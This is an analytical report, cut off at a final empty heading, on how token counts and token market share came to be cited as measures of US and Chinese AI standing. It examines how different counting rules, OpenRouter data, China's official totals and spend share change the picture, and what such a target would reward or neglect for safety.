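# Market share of AI tokens as a national target: what it rewards and neglects in AI safety

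## Tokens, and how they became a measure of national standing

A token is the unit of text, image, sound or video that an AI model reads or produces. Companies that run AI models count tokens to measure use and bill customers. In 2025 and 2026, officials in the United States and China also began to cite tokens, or the market share that tokens might measure, as evidence of their countries' standing in AI. Token share is the fraction of all tokens processed in a period that is attributed to one country's models, chips or companies. It matters for AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, because labs and governments may change what they build to raise it. A correct answer, a wrong answer and working instructions for a crime all add the same amount to a token count if they are the same length.

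### From a sentence to a bill

In text, a token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Software splits a sentence into tokens and gives each one a number, and the model works on the numbers. *重庆出台政策率先布局“词元经济”* (雍 and 吴, 2026), a state newspaper article, reports that Yang Fan, a data official in the Chinese city of Chongqing, compared tokens to toy building blocks at a briefing. Sound and images are split into tokens in a similar way. *Tokenpolitik*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a token in an audio model as the smallest discrete piece of a continuous sound wave.

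Training a model sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Developers train a model a few times, but inference happens whenever anyone uses it, so public figures for a country's daily tokens are in effect figures for inference.

AI companies commonly charge for inference at three rates. Input is the text the model reads, including the user's question, any attached documents, and the earlier part of the conversation. Cached input is the part of that text that the company's machines have processed recently and for which they have kept the intermediate results. It is discounted because reusing those results avoids most of the computation. Output is the text the model writes. It usually costs the most because a model can read a long text in parallel but has to write one token at a time, with another pass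 through the network for each.

Suppose a company charges 2 dollars per million tokens of new input, 20 cents for cached input and 10 dollars for output. A user asks a follow-up question about a long contract and gets a one-page reply.

| | Tokens | Part of the count | Cost | Part of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 | 18% | 0.40 cents | 26% |
| Cached input | 8,000 | 73% | 0.16 cents | 10% |
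| Output | 1,000 | 9% | 1.00 cent | 64% |

Nearly three quarters of the tokens in this example are text the machines had already processed, and they account for a tenth of the revenue. Anyone comparing countries by tokens has to decide whether to count these tokens.

Ordinary consumers now buy tokens directly. *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that the AI companies Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek sold selected token products at up to half price on shopping sites during China's "Double 11" shopping festival in November 2026. One Beijing worker who had spent 200 yuan compared the purchase to a phone plan.

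### Agents, open-weight models and the AI stack

Much of the recent growth in tokens comes from agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a database and rereading its own earlier work. One instruction from a user can set off many calls to the model. If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000 tokens of notes and tool results, it reads 24,000 tokens at its twentieth step and 290,000 over all twenty steps. The Chinese financial group CITIC estimates that one agent task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot session. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*, a June 2026 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, cites this estimate to explain why Chinese demand for computing rose so fast.

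An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers send requests to it. Companies choose open-weight models to keep control of their data, to adapt the model to their own work, or to save money. The best-known open-weight models now come from Chinese firms. Developers of open-weight models often don't know how many tokens their models process, since a bank running a downloaded model on its own servers has no reason to report its use.

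The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Officials list the layers slightly differently. GovCIO's *White House Science Chief* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named cloud companies, chips, models and applications. These differences matter when someone has to assign a token to a country. According to CSIS, many American businesses are trying out Chinese open-weight models on American platforms. Whether a token from such a service counts as Chinese or American depends on whether it is classified by model or by platform.

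### "The metric is market share"

The American version of the measure started as a remark about computing power. On 10 June 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told an Amazon cloud conference in Washington that if American technology made up 80 percent of "global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", MeriTalk reported. In Pittsburgh on 15 July, he applied the 80 percent figure to market share instead. He said that if American companies had, say, 80 percent of the market in five years, the United States would have won, but if the Chinese company Huawei had that share, the United States would have done something "very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025).

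Sacks did not specify which market he meant. Huawei is known chiefly for telecommunications equipment and chips, which suggests a share of hardware, but a share of AI held by "American companies" could as easily mean models and applications. His reasoning for the figure was clearer. At the June event, he contrasted Washington's habit of restricting technology with Silicon Valley's habit of getting people to adopt it, and argued that a technology company wins when its product becomes the standard. Such a company would normally measure its success by market share.

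Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who was then the senior White House policy adviser on AI, took up the same idea at a Politico conference on 16 September 2025. Krishnan said the world should be using "our stack, our chips, our models", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He cited a recent agreement with the United Arab Emirates, under which partners there would build data centres aligned with the United States and buy American-made chips.

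The next day, at an event held by the news site Axios, Krishnan summarized the formula as "the metric is market share." Asked in effect how anyone would calculate that share across chips, models and applications, the adviser suggested tracking token inferences. This has some merit, because a sold chip can sit unused in a warehouse, whereas a token shows that somebody used the whole stack. But Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* called the idea much easier to state than to carry out, particularly for use of the Chinese stack, and advised readers to "consider it to be aspirational."

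Within about three months, the American measure had changed from computing power to an unspecified market, and then to tokens. A country could lead on one of these while trailing on another.

People also often measure national standing by compute share and benchmark rank. Compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that a country owns, hosts or supplies, and it is close to what Sacks described in June 2025. Benchmark rank is a model's place on a test or public leaderboard, and commentators treat it as a sign of how advanced the model's home country is.

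American officials have also pointed to a simpler measure, the stock market. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) said that the largest American AI and chip companies were each worth more than the entire FTSE 100, the index of Britain's biggest listed firms. Krishnan cited similar evidence on 28 July 2026, less than a month after leaving the White House, in an interview published as Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*. The host, the lawyer John Quinn, asked whether the United States was really ahead, given an impressive new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Krishnan asked in reply which models Quinn and his clients used every day, and Quinn named Claude and OpenAI's. Krishnan then asked which AI companies had the highest market capitalisation, a measure he called "a little bit of a scoreboard".

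Neither entry on that scoreboard is a token count. Two days before the interview, Chinese models completed their thirteenth straight week ahead of American ones in tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presented this as first place in the world. Krishnan was by then a private citizen speaking on a podcast, so it would be unfair to read too much into his answer. He also conceded that the American lead was small, because developers can build open-weight models that come very close to the best closed ones. Still, he and Xinhua each chose a number on which their own side was winning, and both numbers may well be accurate.

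### China's settlement unit

China has published a count of the tokens it processes but not its market share, which was the only measure the American statements offered. According to the National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, the country's average daily "token calls" rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. By June the reported figure was above 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), which notes that the number measures processing and does not count users or models.

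Liu Liehong, the agency's head, has treated the series as evidence of national strength. At a press conference on 24 March 2026, he said the increase showed that AI development was entering a period of rapid growth and that the sector was becoming much more competitive (Zhu, 2026, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). The claim about growth follows fairly directly from the numbers, but the claim about competitiveness needs a comparison with other countries, which a domestic total does not include.

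In the same month, Liu gave the token an official Chinese name, *ciyuan* (词元). *Ci* means word, and *yuan* suggests an origin or basic element. *“词元”成为Token的中文翻译* (刘, 2026) explained that two other translations in circulation had awkward associations. One is the term for a cryptocurrency coin, and the other is the term for a token that grants access to a computer system. Officially, a *ciyuan* is the smallest unit of information that a large model processes, and it is "measurable, priceable, and tradable". Liu also called it a "settlement unit" between those who supply the technology and those who want to use it.

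The commercial half explains why a data agency is so interested. A government that wants to build a market needs a unit to sell in, much as an electricity market needs the kilowatt-hour. Chinese commentators take the comparison with electricity quite literally. Power sells for about 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) cites industry estimates that turning it into AI services can multiply its value by up to 22 times. Liu and others call the sale of these services abroad "token exports". In June 2026 the agency published a plan for industry datasets that tentatively asked companies to explore trading in tokens and a token-based system for valuing data. By August, official statistics included token services under "data resource products", according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026).

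State-owned companies have begun to present token volume as a business result in itself. *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿* (杨, 2026) reports that China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, announced at an event in December 2026 that the company had handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October. He gave the figure alongside growth in revenue from intelligent services.

### Indicators and targets

An indicator is a number people watch to learn something, while a target is a number they are rewarded for improving. When a hospital tracks waiting times to find out where patients get stuck, those times are an indicator. They become a target once managers' bonuses depend on them, and some managers will then look for ways to shorten the recorded wait without treating anyone sooner.

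On this definition, the two governments have so far produced statements and statistics. No government is known to have adopted a binding numerical target for its share of the world's tokens. Sacks's 80 percent came with a date, but he offered it at a conference, with "say" in front of it, and it carried no duty for any agency and no penalty for failure. The United States does have a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, which would presumably raise its market share if it worked. China's daily token count is a statistic that officials cite with satisfaction.

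At the local level, token targets are harder to distinguish from capacity targets. Several Chinese local governments issued token plans in the autumn of 2026, with numerical goals that mostly concern capacity. The development zone in Guangzhou wants four "token factories", data centres built for inference, each with around ten thousand AI chips, by 2028, according to *3年建成4个万卡级工厂！广州开发区绘制词元经济全新“施工图”* (叶, 孙 and 曹, 2026). Chongqing's plan, which 雍 and 吴 introduced by calling the token a new yardstick of a city's digital competitiveness, sets goals for computing power, datasets and the growth of the data industry. It also includes vouchers worth up to 1 million yuan to subsidise token services. Beijing's first token factory, which opened in June 2026 with a capacity of 1.4 trillion tokens a day, has a long-term goal for daily output, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Token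 Factory Officially Put into Operation* (2026). That is a target for tokens in the strict sense, but it covers only one facility and doesn't concern market share.

The city of Beijing published its own token plan on 18 September 2026, and one city official, Zhang Jinrui, claimed that more than half of the country's tokens come from the capital. His colleague Chen Guangming told 经济日报 (2026), in *北京前瞻布局词元经济新赛道*, that people readily notice how many tokens a service consumes but should look at the intelligence behind them, and that some tokens are simply "idling" (空转). The plan includes a system for testing token quality and a grading standard for token factories. The criteria the newspaper lists for that standard are the number of models a factory supports, its speed, the delay before the first token, how often it can reuse cached text, and its energy efficiency. These all concern how well the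 factory runs, so a factory could score highly on every one while serving a model that gives dangerous advice.

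## What token share counts

Token share is a fraction, with one country's tokens on top and all the tokens in the count underneath. The formula for a country c is:

S(c) = Σ a(r, c) × n(r) ÷ Σ n(r)

The sums run over requests to models. For each request r, n(r) is the number of tokens, and a(r, c) is the fraction of the request attributed to country c, usually 0 or 1. There is no agreed way to decide which requests to include, which of their tokens to count, or what makes a token Chinese or American. Depending on these choices, the same use of AI can give China a narrow or an overwhelming lead, and counting money instead of tokens can put the United States ahead.

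### One request, four countries

An Indian insurance firm that wants summaries of its claims might pay an American hosting company to run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in an Irish data centre. If the firm uses a billion tokens a month, those tokens could count towards the share of India, the United States, China or Ireland, depending on how share is measured.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Whose share rises |
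|---|---|---|
| Model | Who trained the model | China |
| Chip | Who designed the chips | United States |
| Host | Which company runs the model | United States |
| Location | Where the data centre stands | Ireland |
| Customer | Who uses the answers | India |

The chip rule could credit either the United States, where Nvidia designs its chips, or Taiwan, where most of its advanced ones are made. A rule based on the whole AI stack, in the spirit of Krishnan's "our stack, our chips, our models", would credit the tokens to no country, because no single country supplied every layer. An analyst could also split the credit equally among the model, the chips and the host, which would give the United States 667 million tokens and China 333 million.

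The model rule is the usual one, probably because OpenRouter publishes model names, but some models are hard to assign to a country. Anyone can alter an open-weight model and release the result under a new name. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of the platform's data, lists TNG Tech, a German consulting firm, among the Chinese labs, presumably because TNG built its best-known models from DeepSeek's. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed the author of a new model, Tinsel Alpha, only as "stealth", so nobody can assign that model to a country until its developer comes forward.

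China's token share is much smaller under the customer rule than under the model rule. Liao estimated in *China AI System #4* that mainland China contributed only 5 to 6 percent of total token volume, while Chinese open models accounted for roughly 20 percent. At least 14 of those 20 points must therefore have come from customers outside mainland China. Many of these customers are American. In *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026), OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, says Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies".

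Liao also asks whether the profit goes to the model's developer or to the company that bills for its use. In the Indian example, the American host does the billing, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing, because releasing a model's weights does not by itself give the developer a share of what others charge to run it.

### How OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter adds prompt tokens, which are everything a model reads for a request, to completion tokens, which are everything it writes. A cached token therefore counts as much as a new one. Each provider supplies its own token counts, using its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenRouter warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. If one company's tokenizer splits a document into 1,000 tokens and a rival's splits it into 1,300, the rival is credited with 30 percent more tokens for the same document.

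The public ranking includes free use. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth in early December, with 4.56 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter also has a series for paid tokens, which excludes free models, internal accounts, reseller traffic and requests that customers make with their own keys from AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Counting only paid tokens would remove Nemotron's free version from the American total.

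### 53 to 9, or 85 to 15

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributed 111.16 trillion of them to Chinese models and 19.21 trillion to American ones. It did not attribute the remaining 79.63 trillion, 38 percent of the total, to any country. Chinese models therefore had 53 percent of all tokens and American models 9 percent, but their shares rise to 85 and 15 percent if only the 130.37 trillion attributed tokens are counted.

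Those tokens went to models below ninth place. *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026), a report on the same week from a Chinese state portal, gives a volume for each of the six Chinese models in the top nine. The volumes range from 65.1 trillion for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 down to 4.07 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and their sum of 111.26 trillion matches the published Chinese total apart from rounding. The American total covers the other three models in the top nine, which were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The two totals leave out every other model from either country, including all of Google's.

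China still led that week. Even if every uncredited token had gone to an American model, the American total would have been 98.84 trillion, less than China's 111.16 trillion. If every one had gone to a Chinese model, China's share would have been 91 percent. The published figures therefore put the Chinese share between 53 and 91 percent, although newspapers print it to two decimal places.

Other weeks have the same gap. *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) gives the figures for September, and *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives those for October. For the last week of November, *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the two national figures, and *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) gives the total.

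| Week in 2026 | Total (trillions) | Chinese | American | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 (50%) | 18.97 (11%) | 39% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 (53%) | 19.21 (9%) | 38% |
| 23–29 November | 250 | 165.94 (66%) | 13.94 (6%) | 28% |

Counting the uncredited tokens, the United States could have been ahead in the September week, with up to 65.8 trillion against 61.2 trillion. That's unlikely, but the published numbers don't rule it out. The totals are also a little uncertain. For the week of 9 November, OpenRouter's annual report gives 182 trillion tokens, while Yicai's growth rate implies about 194 trillion.

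The American figure seems to drop by 27 percent in the last week of November, probably in large part because one model fell off the list. OpenRouter's December ranking gives each model's volume and its change from the week before, which puts the previous week's volumes at about 6.7 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.2 trillion for GPT-6 Luna. Together they make 13.9 trillion, almost exactly the published American total. Nemotron, at about 4.4 trillion, appears to have slipped to tenth place, which removed all its tokens from the count. This is a reconstruction, and the two periods may differ by a day. A Chinese notice about that week, 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算：11月23日至29日上榜中国AI大模型周调用量165.94万亿Token* (2026), specifies that its total covers models "on the list" (上榜). The English report leaves those words out of its headline.

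China's lead is much smaller when tokens are counted by company instead of by individual model. For the week of 30 March to 5 April 2026, Yang reports 12.96 trillion Chinese tokens and 3.03 trillion American ones out of 27 trillion, or more than four to one. CodeSOTA used OpenRouter's totals by company for the four weeks to mid-April. The Chinese companies on its list had 52 percent of tokens, while Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia together had 37 percent, or 1.4 to one. Customers of the American companies probably spread their use over more models, few of which were used enough to reach the top nine.

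A better count than this would not be hard to produce. OpenRouter lets anyone with an account download daily token volumes for the top fifty models, plus a combined total for the rest. Somebody would have to assign each of the fifty models a nationality and update the list as new models came out.

Without a stated counting rule, even a share of one platform in one month can be almost meaningless. Chu cites CNBC as reporting that Chinese models had 6 to 13 percent of OpenRouter use in February 2026. Yang's references include an article from the same month with a headline figure of 61 percent. The two figures probably have different denominators or count different things, since measurement error could hardly explain so large a gap.

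### Why agents weigh so much

Most tokens on OpenRouter now pass through agents. The company cannot see who or what is behind a request, so it looks at the behaviour of each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. It scores each key from 0 to 1 based on seven signals, including how often the key calls tools and the time between its requests. OpenRouter labels a key agentic at 0.5 or above and human below 0.25. Some keys will be mislabelled, and a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" key. But the two groups behave so differently that the exact cut-off probably doesn't matter much. In October 2026, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for human keys, and used a tool in 80 percent of requests, compared with 1 percent.

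In November, agentic keys made 21 percent of requests and accounted for 79 percent of tokens. A country's share of requests could therefore be quite different from its share of tokens. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, has used the number of OpenRouter requests to measure how widely people adopt a model.

The difference comes from the length of the requests. The average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human key, and 99 percent of agentic tokens were input. Agents read so much because a model keeps no memory between calls. At each step, the software has to send back the instructions, the files and everything the agent has done so far. If the agent starts with p tokens and each step adds d more, then over k steps it reads:

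k × p + d × k(k − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The agent in the earlier example, which read 290,000 tokens over twenty steps, would read 980,000 over forty. Of the 290,000 tokens, only 24,000 are read for the first time, and the other 92 percent are repeats. A more capable agent doing the same job in ten steps would read 95,000 tokens, so the weaker agent would add about three times as much to its country's total.

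Most of this rereading is cheap. On OpenRouter, a new input token costs on average nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. If the cache holds all the repeated text and output makes up 1 percent of tokens, the repeated text accounts for about half the bill for the twenty-step run. Tokens do cost less for real agents than for people. In the week of 9 November, a million tokens cost 12 cents on agentic keys and 41 cents on human keys. In early January, they had cost more on agentic keys, at 1 dollar compared with 82 cents.

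An increase in tokens may mean that more people are using AI, that the same people are giving it longer jobs, or that an agent is repeating steps without making progress. Agents do get work done with their tokens, and it is sensible for one to reread its notes before changing a database, but a token count doesn't distinguish this from unproductive repetition.

### Tokens and money

Spend share is the fraction of the money paid for tokens that goes to one country's models or to one type of model. The formula is the same as for token share, with the price of each request in place of its number of tokens. Cached text therefore counts for little, and free use does not count.

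On OpenRouter, the two measures point in opposite directions. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models still took nearly three quarters of the money. Taking "nearly three quarters" as 74 percent, the difference in price follows in two steps:

- Closed models had 74 percent of spending on 22 percent of tokens, and 74 ÷ 22 = 3.4.
- Open-weight models had 26 percent of spending on 78 percent of tokens, and 26 ÷ 78 = 0.33.

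Customers paid, on average, about ten times as much for a token from a closed model as for one from an open-weight model (3.4 divided by 0.33). The price difference for the same job may differ from this, because the open-weight group includes free versions and, if it also handles more of the agents' work, more of its tokens are cheap cached text.

"Open-weight" does not mean "Chinese" either, since Nemotron is both open-weight and American. CodeSOTA's figures from April allow a comparison by country. It estimated spending by multiplying each company's tokens by the average price of its models. Anthropic had 12.3 percent of tokens and 45.8 percent of estimated spending, while DeepSeek had 6.3 percent of tokens and 0.9 percent of spending. With these figures and Yang's, the early spring of 2026 comes out as follows:

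| Rule | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, leading models only (Yang) | 48% | 11% |
| Tokens, all companies on the list (CodeSOTA) | 52% | 37% |
| Estimated spending, same companies (CodeSOTA) | 22% | 78% |

An official in either capital could find a row in this table that puts their own country ahead. The spending row is an estimate based on catalogue prices, but later OpenRouter data also puts Western models ahead on the task where customers spend the most. The Chinese state portal reports that this task was running programs, and that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of the money spent on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, took 10.1 percent.

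Spend share is the better guide to what customers think a model is worth, because they pay to use it, but it also has flaws. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays for electricity and staff but buys no tokens, so spend share leaves out its use. A developer that halves its prices and keeps the same customers loses spend share even though it serves them just as well. The money for an open-weight model goes first to the company hosting it, so "spending on Chinese models" may be mostly income for American companies.

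### What OpenRouter leaves out

Yicai explains that OpenRouter's total covers only traffic through its platform and excludes AI companies' own interfaces, cloud platforms, models on customers' own premises, consumer apps and web products. But Chu's article in the state newspaper Global Times presents the total as the number of tokens that AI models "worldwide" processed. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, told the Chinese state portal that the figures are a reference point and don't fully measure demand or competitiveness.

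These gaps matter more because OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. A router is most useful to developers who compare prices and switch models often. A company that has settled on ChatGPT or Claude can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those tokens never reach OpenRouter. Its data therefore probably overstate Chinese models' share of use in Western countries. The data also omit nearly all use inside China, where people use domestic apps and clouds, and this omission understates Chinese models' global share.

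Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway to many companies' models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models handled 56 percent of Vercel's tokens in August 2026, their first majority there. So the shift towards open-weight models is not limited to OpenRouter. But Vercel's customers are also developers who chose a service with many models, and they may have the same habits as OpenRouter's users.

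### China's official count

The National Data Administration's figure of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 is about 36 times OpenRouter's, which was 27 trillion for the week of 30 March, or 3.9 trillion a day. The two counts also seem to follow different rules on nationality. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), relaying the state broadcaster, describes the official series as domestic (国内) token calls, which suggests that it counts tokens by location. The Indian firm's billion tokens in Ireland would then raise China's share on OpenRouter but not its official total.

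More than four fifths of the March figure may come from one company. Yang, a professor of strategy at the business school CEIBS, first tried to account for the 140 trillion from known sources and found that the cloud platforms' public figures fell far short. In April, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, disclosed that its Doubao model was processing over 120 trillion tokens a day. That is 86 percent of the national count, although the dates differ by some weeks and nobody has shown that the two figures cover the same kinds of use. If they do, all other models and companies in China together accounted for about 20 trillion.

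Yang believes video explains much of ByteDance's volume. A single AI-generated video can use tens of millions of tokens. One that uses 20 million counts as much as 5,700 average requests from a human user on OpenRouter, and a million such videos a day would come to 20 trillion tokens, a seventh of the March total. Yang gives no breakdown of Doubao's tokens, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026), a report on an official survey of China's internet, the industry analyst Liu Dingding similarly says that a short AI drama can take far more tokens than an article. A country whose companies are good at video will have a high token count regardless of how its banks and factories use AI.

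Public rankings undercount AI use because they leave out models run on private systems. Yang describes Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government offices running models on their own machines. These may well be among the most valuable uses of AI in the country.

By June the figures for China's daily token use no longer agreed. 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), an article about the industry ministry's software plan, put it above 500 trillion. CCID, a research institute under the same ministry, put it above 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). The higher figure means that use grew 3.6-fold in three months, and the lower means that it grew by a quarter. The lower figure better fits the earlier official series, which rose by 40 percent in the three months to March. But the higher one isn't absurd, given that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew almost fivefold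 between the start of April and mid-September.

All three figures were still in use in November 2026. CCID's 175 trillion appeared in the news on 1 November. The survey of China's internet, published on 4 November, used 140 trillion for March, and on 17 November the state broadcaster gave "over 500 trillion" as the latest figure. On 20 November, Liu Liehong said his agency would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, as 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026) reports. Totals that differ by a factor of three are less surprising if companies still measure tokens in different ways.

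### The missing denominator

Calculating China's share of the world's tokens from any of these totals would require a world total, and no public count exists. The American figures would have to come from company announcements, which appear irregularly and cover different things. Yang collected several from 2025. Google's Gemini handled about 14 trillion tokens a day through its developer interface in the last quarter of the year, and OpenAI handled about 8.6 trillion a day in October. Microsoft reported more than 500 trillion for the first half of the year, or just under 3 trillion a day.

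Google had already announced that it was processing over 980 trillion tokens a month across all its products in July 2025. *Beyond a Trillion* (Tunguz, 2025) calculates that this is about 33 trillion a day. That is more than twice the later figure for the developer interface alone. This again raises the question of whether a national count should include internal use, meaning the tokens a company uses to run its own products. Including them at least doubles Google's total. ByteDance also runs large consumer apps, so the same question applies to Doubao's 120 trillion.

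These announcements are easy to misread. Tunguz calculated that Google processed 574 times as many tokens as Microsoft's Foundry service, when the correct ratio is about 20. The calculation used 1.7 trillion tokens as Foundry's monthly volume, but the Microsoft statement quoted in the same article gives 50 trillion for one month, or about 1.7 trillion a day.

China's 140 trillion tokens a day covers a whole country, while OpenAI's 8.6 trillion and Google's 14 trillion each cover only part of one company's business, so these figures don't show that China is far ahead. The American figures are also several months older, and the market can grow quickly. Weekly volume on OpenRouter rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 27 trillion in early April 2026. A fair comparison needs figures from the same month, counted by the same rules.

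## The case that market share serves safety

Even an accurate token share would matter for safety only if a larger share made AI safer. American officials mostly defend market share on other grounds, such as jobs and leadership, but the pieces of a safety argument are scattered through their speeches and through think-tank papers. Put together, it has five premises:

- Widely used systems set technical standards, and their users come to depend on them.
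- This dependence lets the supplier's government insist on security conditions.
- Sales pay for the research that keeps the supplier ahead.
- Customers who can't buy from this supplier will buy from one that is less safe or less accountable.
- Faults come to light sooner in systems that many people use.

Not all the officials who want the market share would put it this way. Kratsios argued in his February 2026 speech in India that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" holds back competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He defined winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption" in May, in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*. But he also spoke there of deploying AI responsibly and said the government needed to get better at evaluating dangerous models.

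### The exports programme and "tokenpolitik"

The main American policy for raising market share abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Consortia of companies offer foreign buyers a complete AI stack, and American diplomats help sell it. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to include hardware, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department expects at least 51 percent of the hardware's value to be American, and it accepts no open-weight models from Chinese developers. A foreign "national champion" can supply the hardware or the models, but only in its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French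 company Mistral providing the models in a package for France.

The programme attracted 78 applications. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times the expected number (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026), but GPPi cites former Commerce officials who had expected far more. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce approved the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Approved consortia get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

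The programme has no target for tokens or market share. Commerce judges proposals on compliance with the rules, contribution to the order's goals, national security risks and cybersecurity. A consortium must therefore explain how it will protect a model from attackers, but it doesn't have to show that the model refuses to help with crimes or tells users the truth. The safety that the programme provides is mostly security against theft, spying and the diversion of chips.

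The "tokenpolitik" proposal, written for CSIS by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan and named after *realpolitik*, starts from the premise that the power best at generating tokens will hold "the commanding heights" of the international system. Jensen and Atalan think Washington has many of the right programmes but lacks a strategy to connect them. Under their plan, the State Department would choose priority countries, Commerce would assemble the companies, and public lenders would finance power plants, cables and data centres in poorer countries. One suggested cluster would combine Turkish infrastructure companies with Azerbaijani energy. The proposal sets no target number of tokens. Its stated aim is "secure, affordable AI capacity" for strategic partners, and a country could have that capacity but use little of it.

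### The Huawei comparison

People have long argued that use creates dependence on infrastructure. Jensen and Atalan cite the Suez Canal, which Britain opposed. Britain bought a 44 percent stake in 1875, once its trade relied on the route. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* makes the same argument about AI, that a system becomes hard for rivals to displace once developers build tools around it and governments fit their purchases to it. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards for developing and using AI will spread with the technology.

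Proponents' favourite precedent is Huawei's telecoms equipment. Huawei sold cheap, complete packages to phone companies around the world. When Washington pressed its allies to keep the company out of their 5G networks for fear of spying, many already used its equipment. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G network and gave operators until the end of 2027. The first Trump administration's Clean Network initiative promoted trusted suppliers instead, with what GPPi calls "mixed results". Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* says the exports programme extends that effort in theory. Proponents conclude that the US should make an affordable offer before a rival's equipment is in place. According to CSIS, Huawei is already building supplier relationships in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where even a weaker chip can appeal to a government if it comes with training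 and maintenance from a familiar supplier.

But replacing a model is much easier than replacing a phone mast. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most used model changed nearly every month. Standards can even make switching easier. DeepSeek and many other companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed, so a developer can switch from OpenAI to one of them by changing a few lines of code.

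The best reply is that dependence forms elsewhere in the stack. A data centre lasts for years, and a tax office that has built its records system around one supplier won't move it every month. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to ask whether a deal involves a use "sticky" enough to become a foundation for more American AI. This reply supports the premise that adoption creates dependence, but it separates dependence from token use. Developers who switch every month use plenty of tokens without becoming very dependent on any supplier, while the tax office may depend heavily on one and use few tokens.

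### Conditions on chips and models

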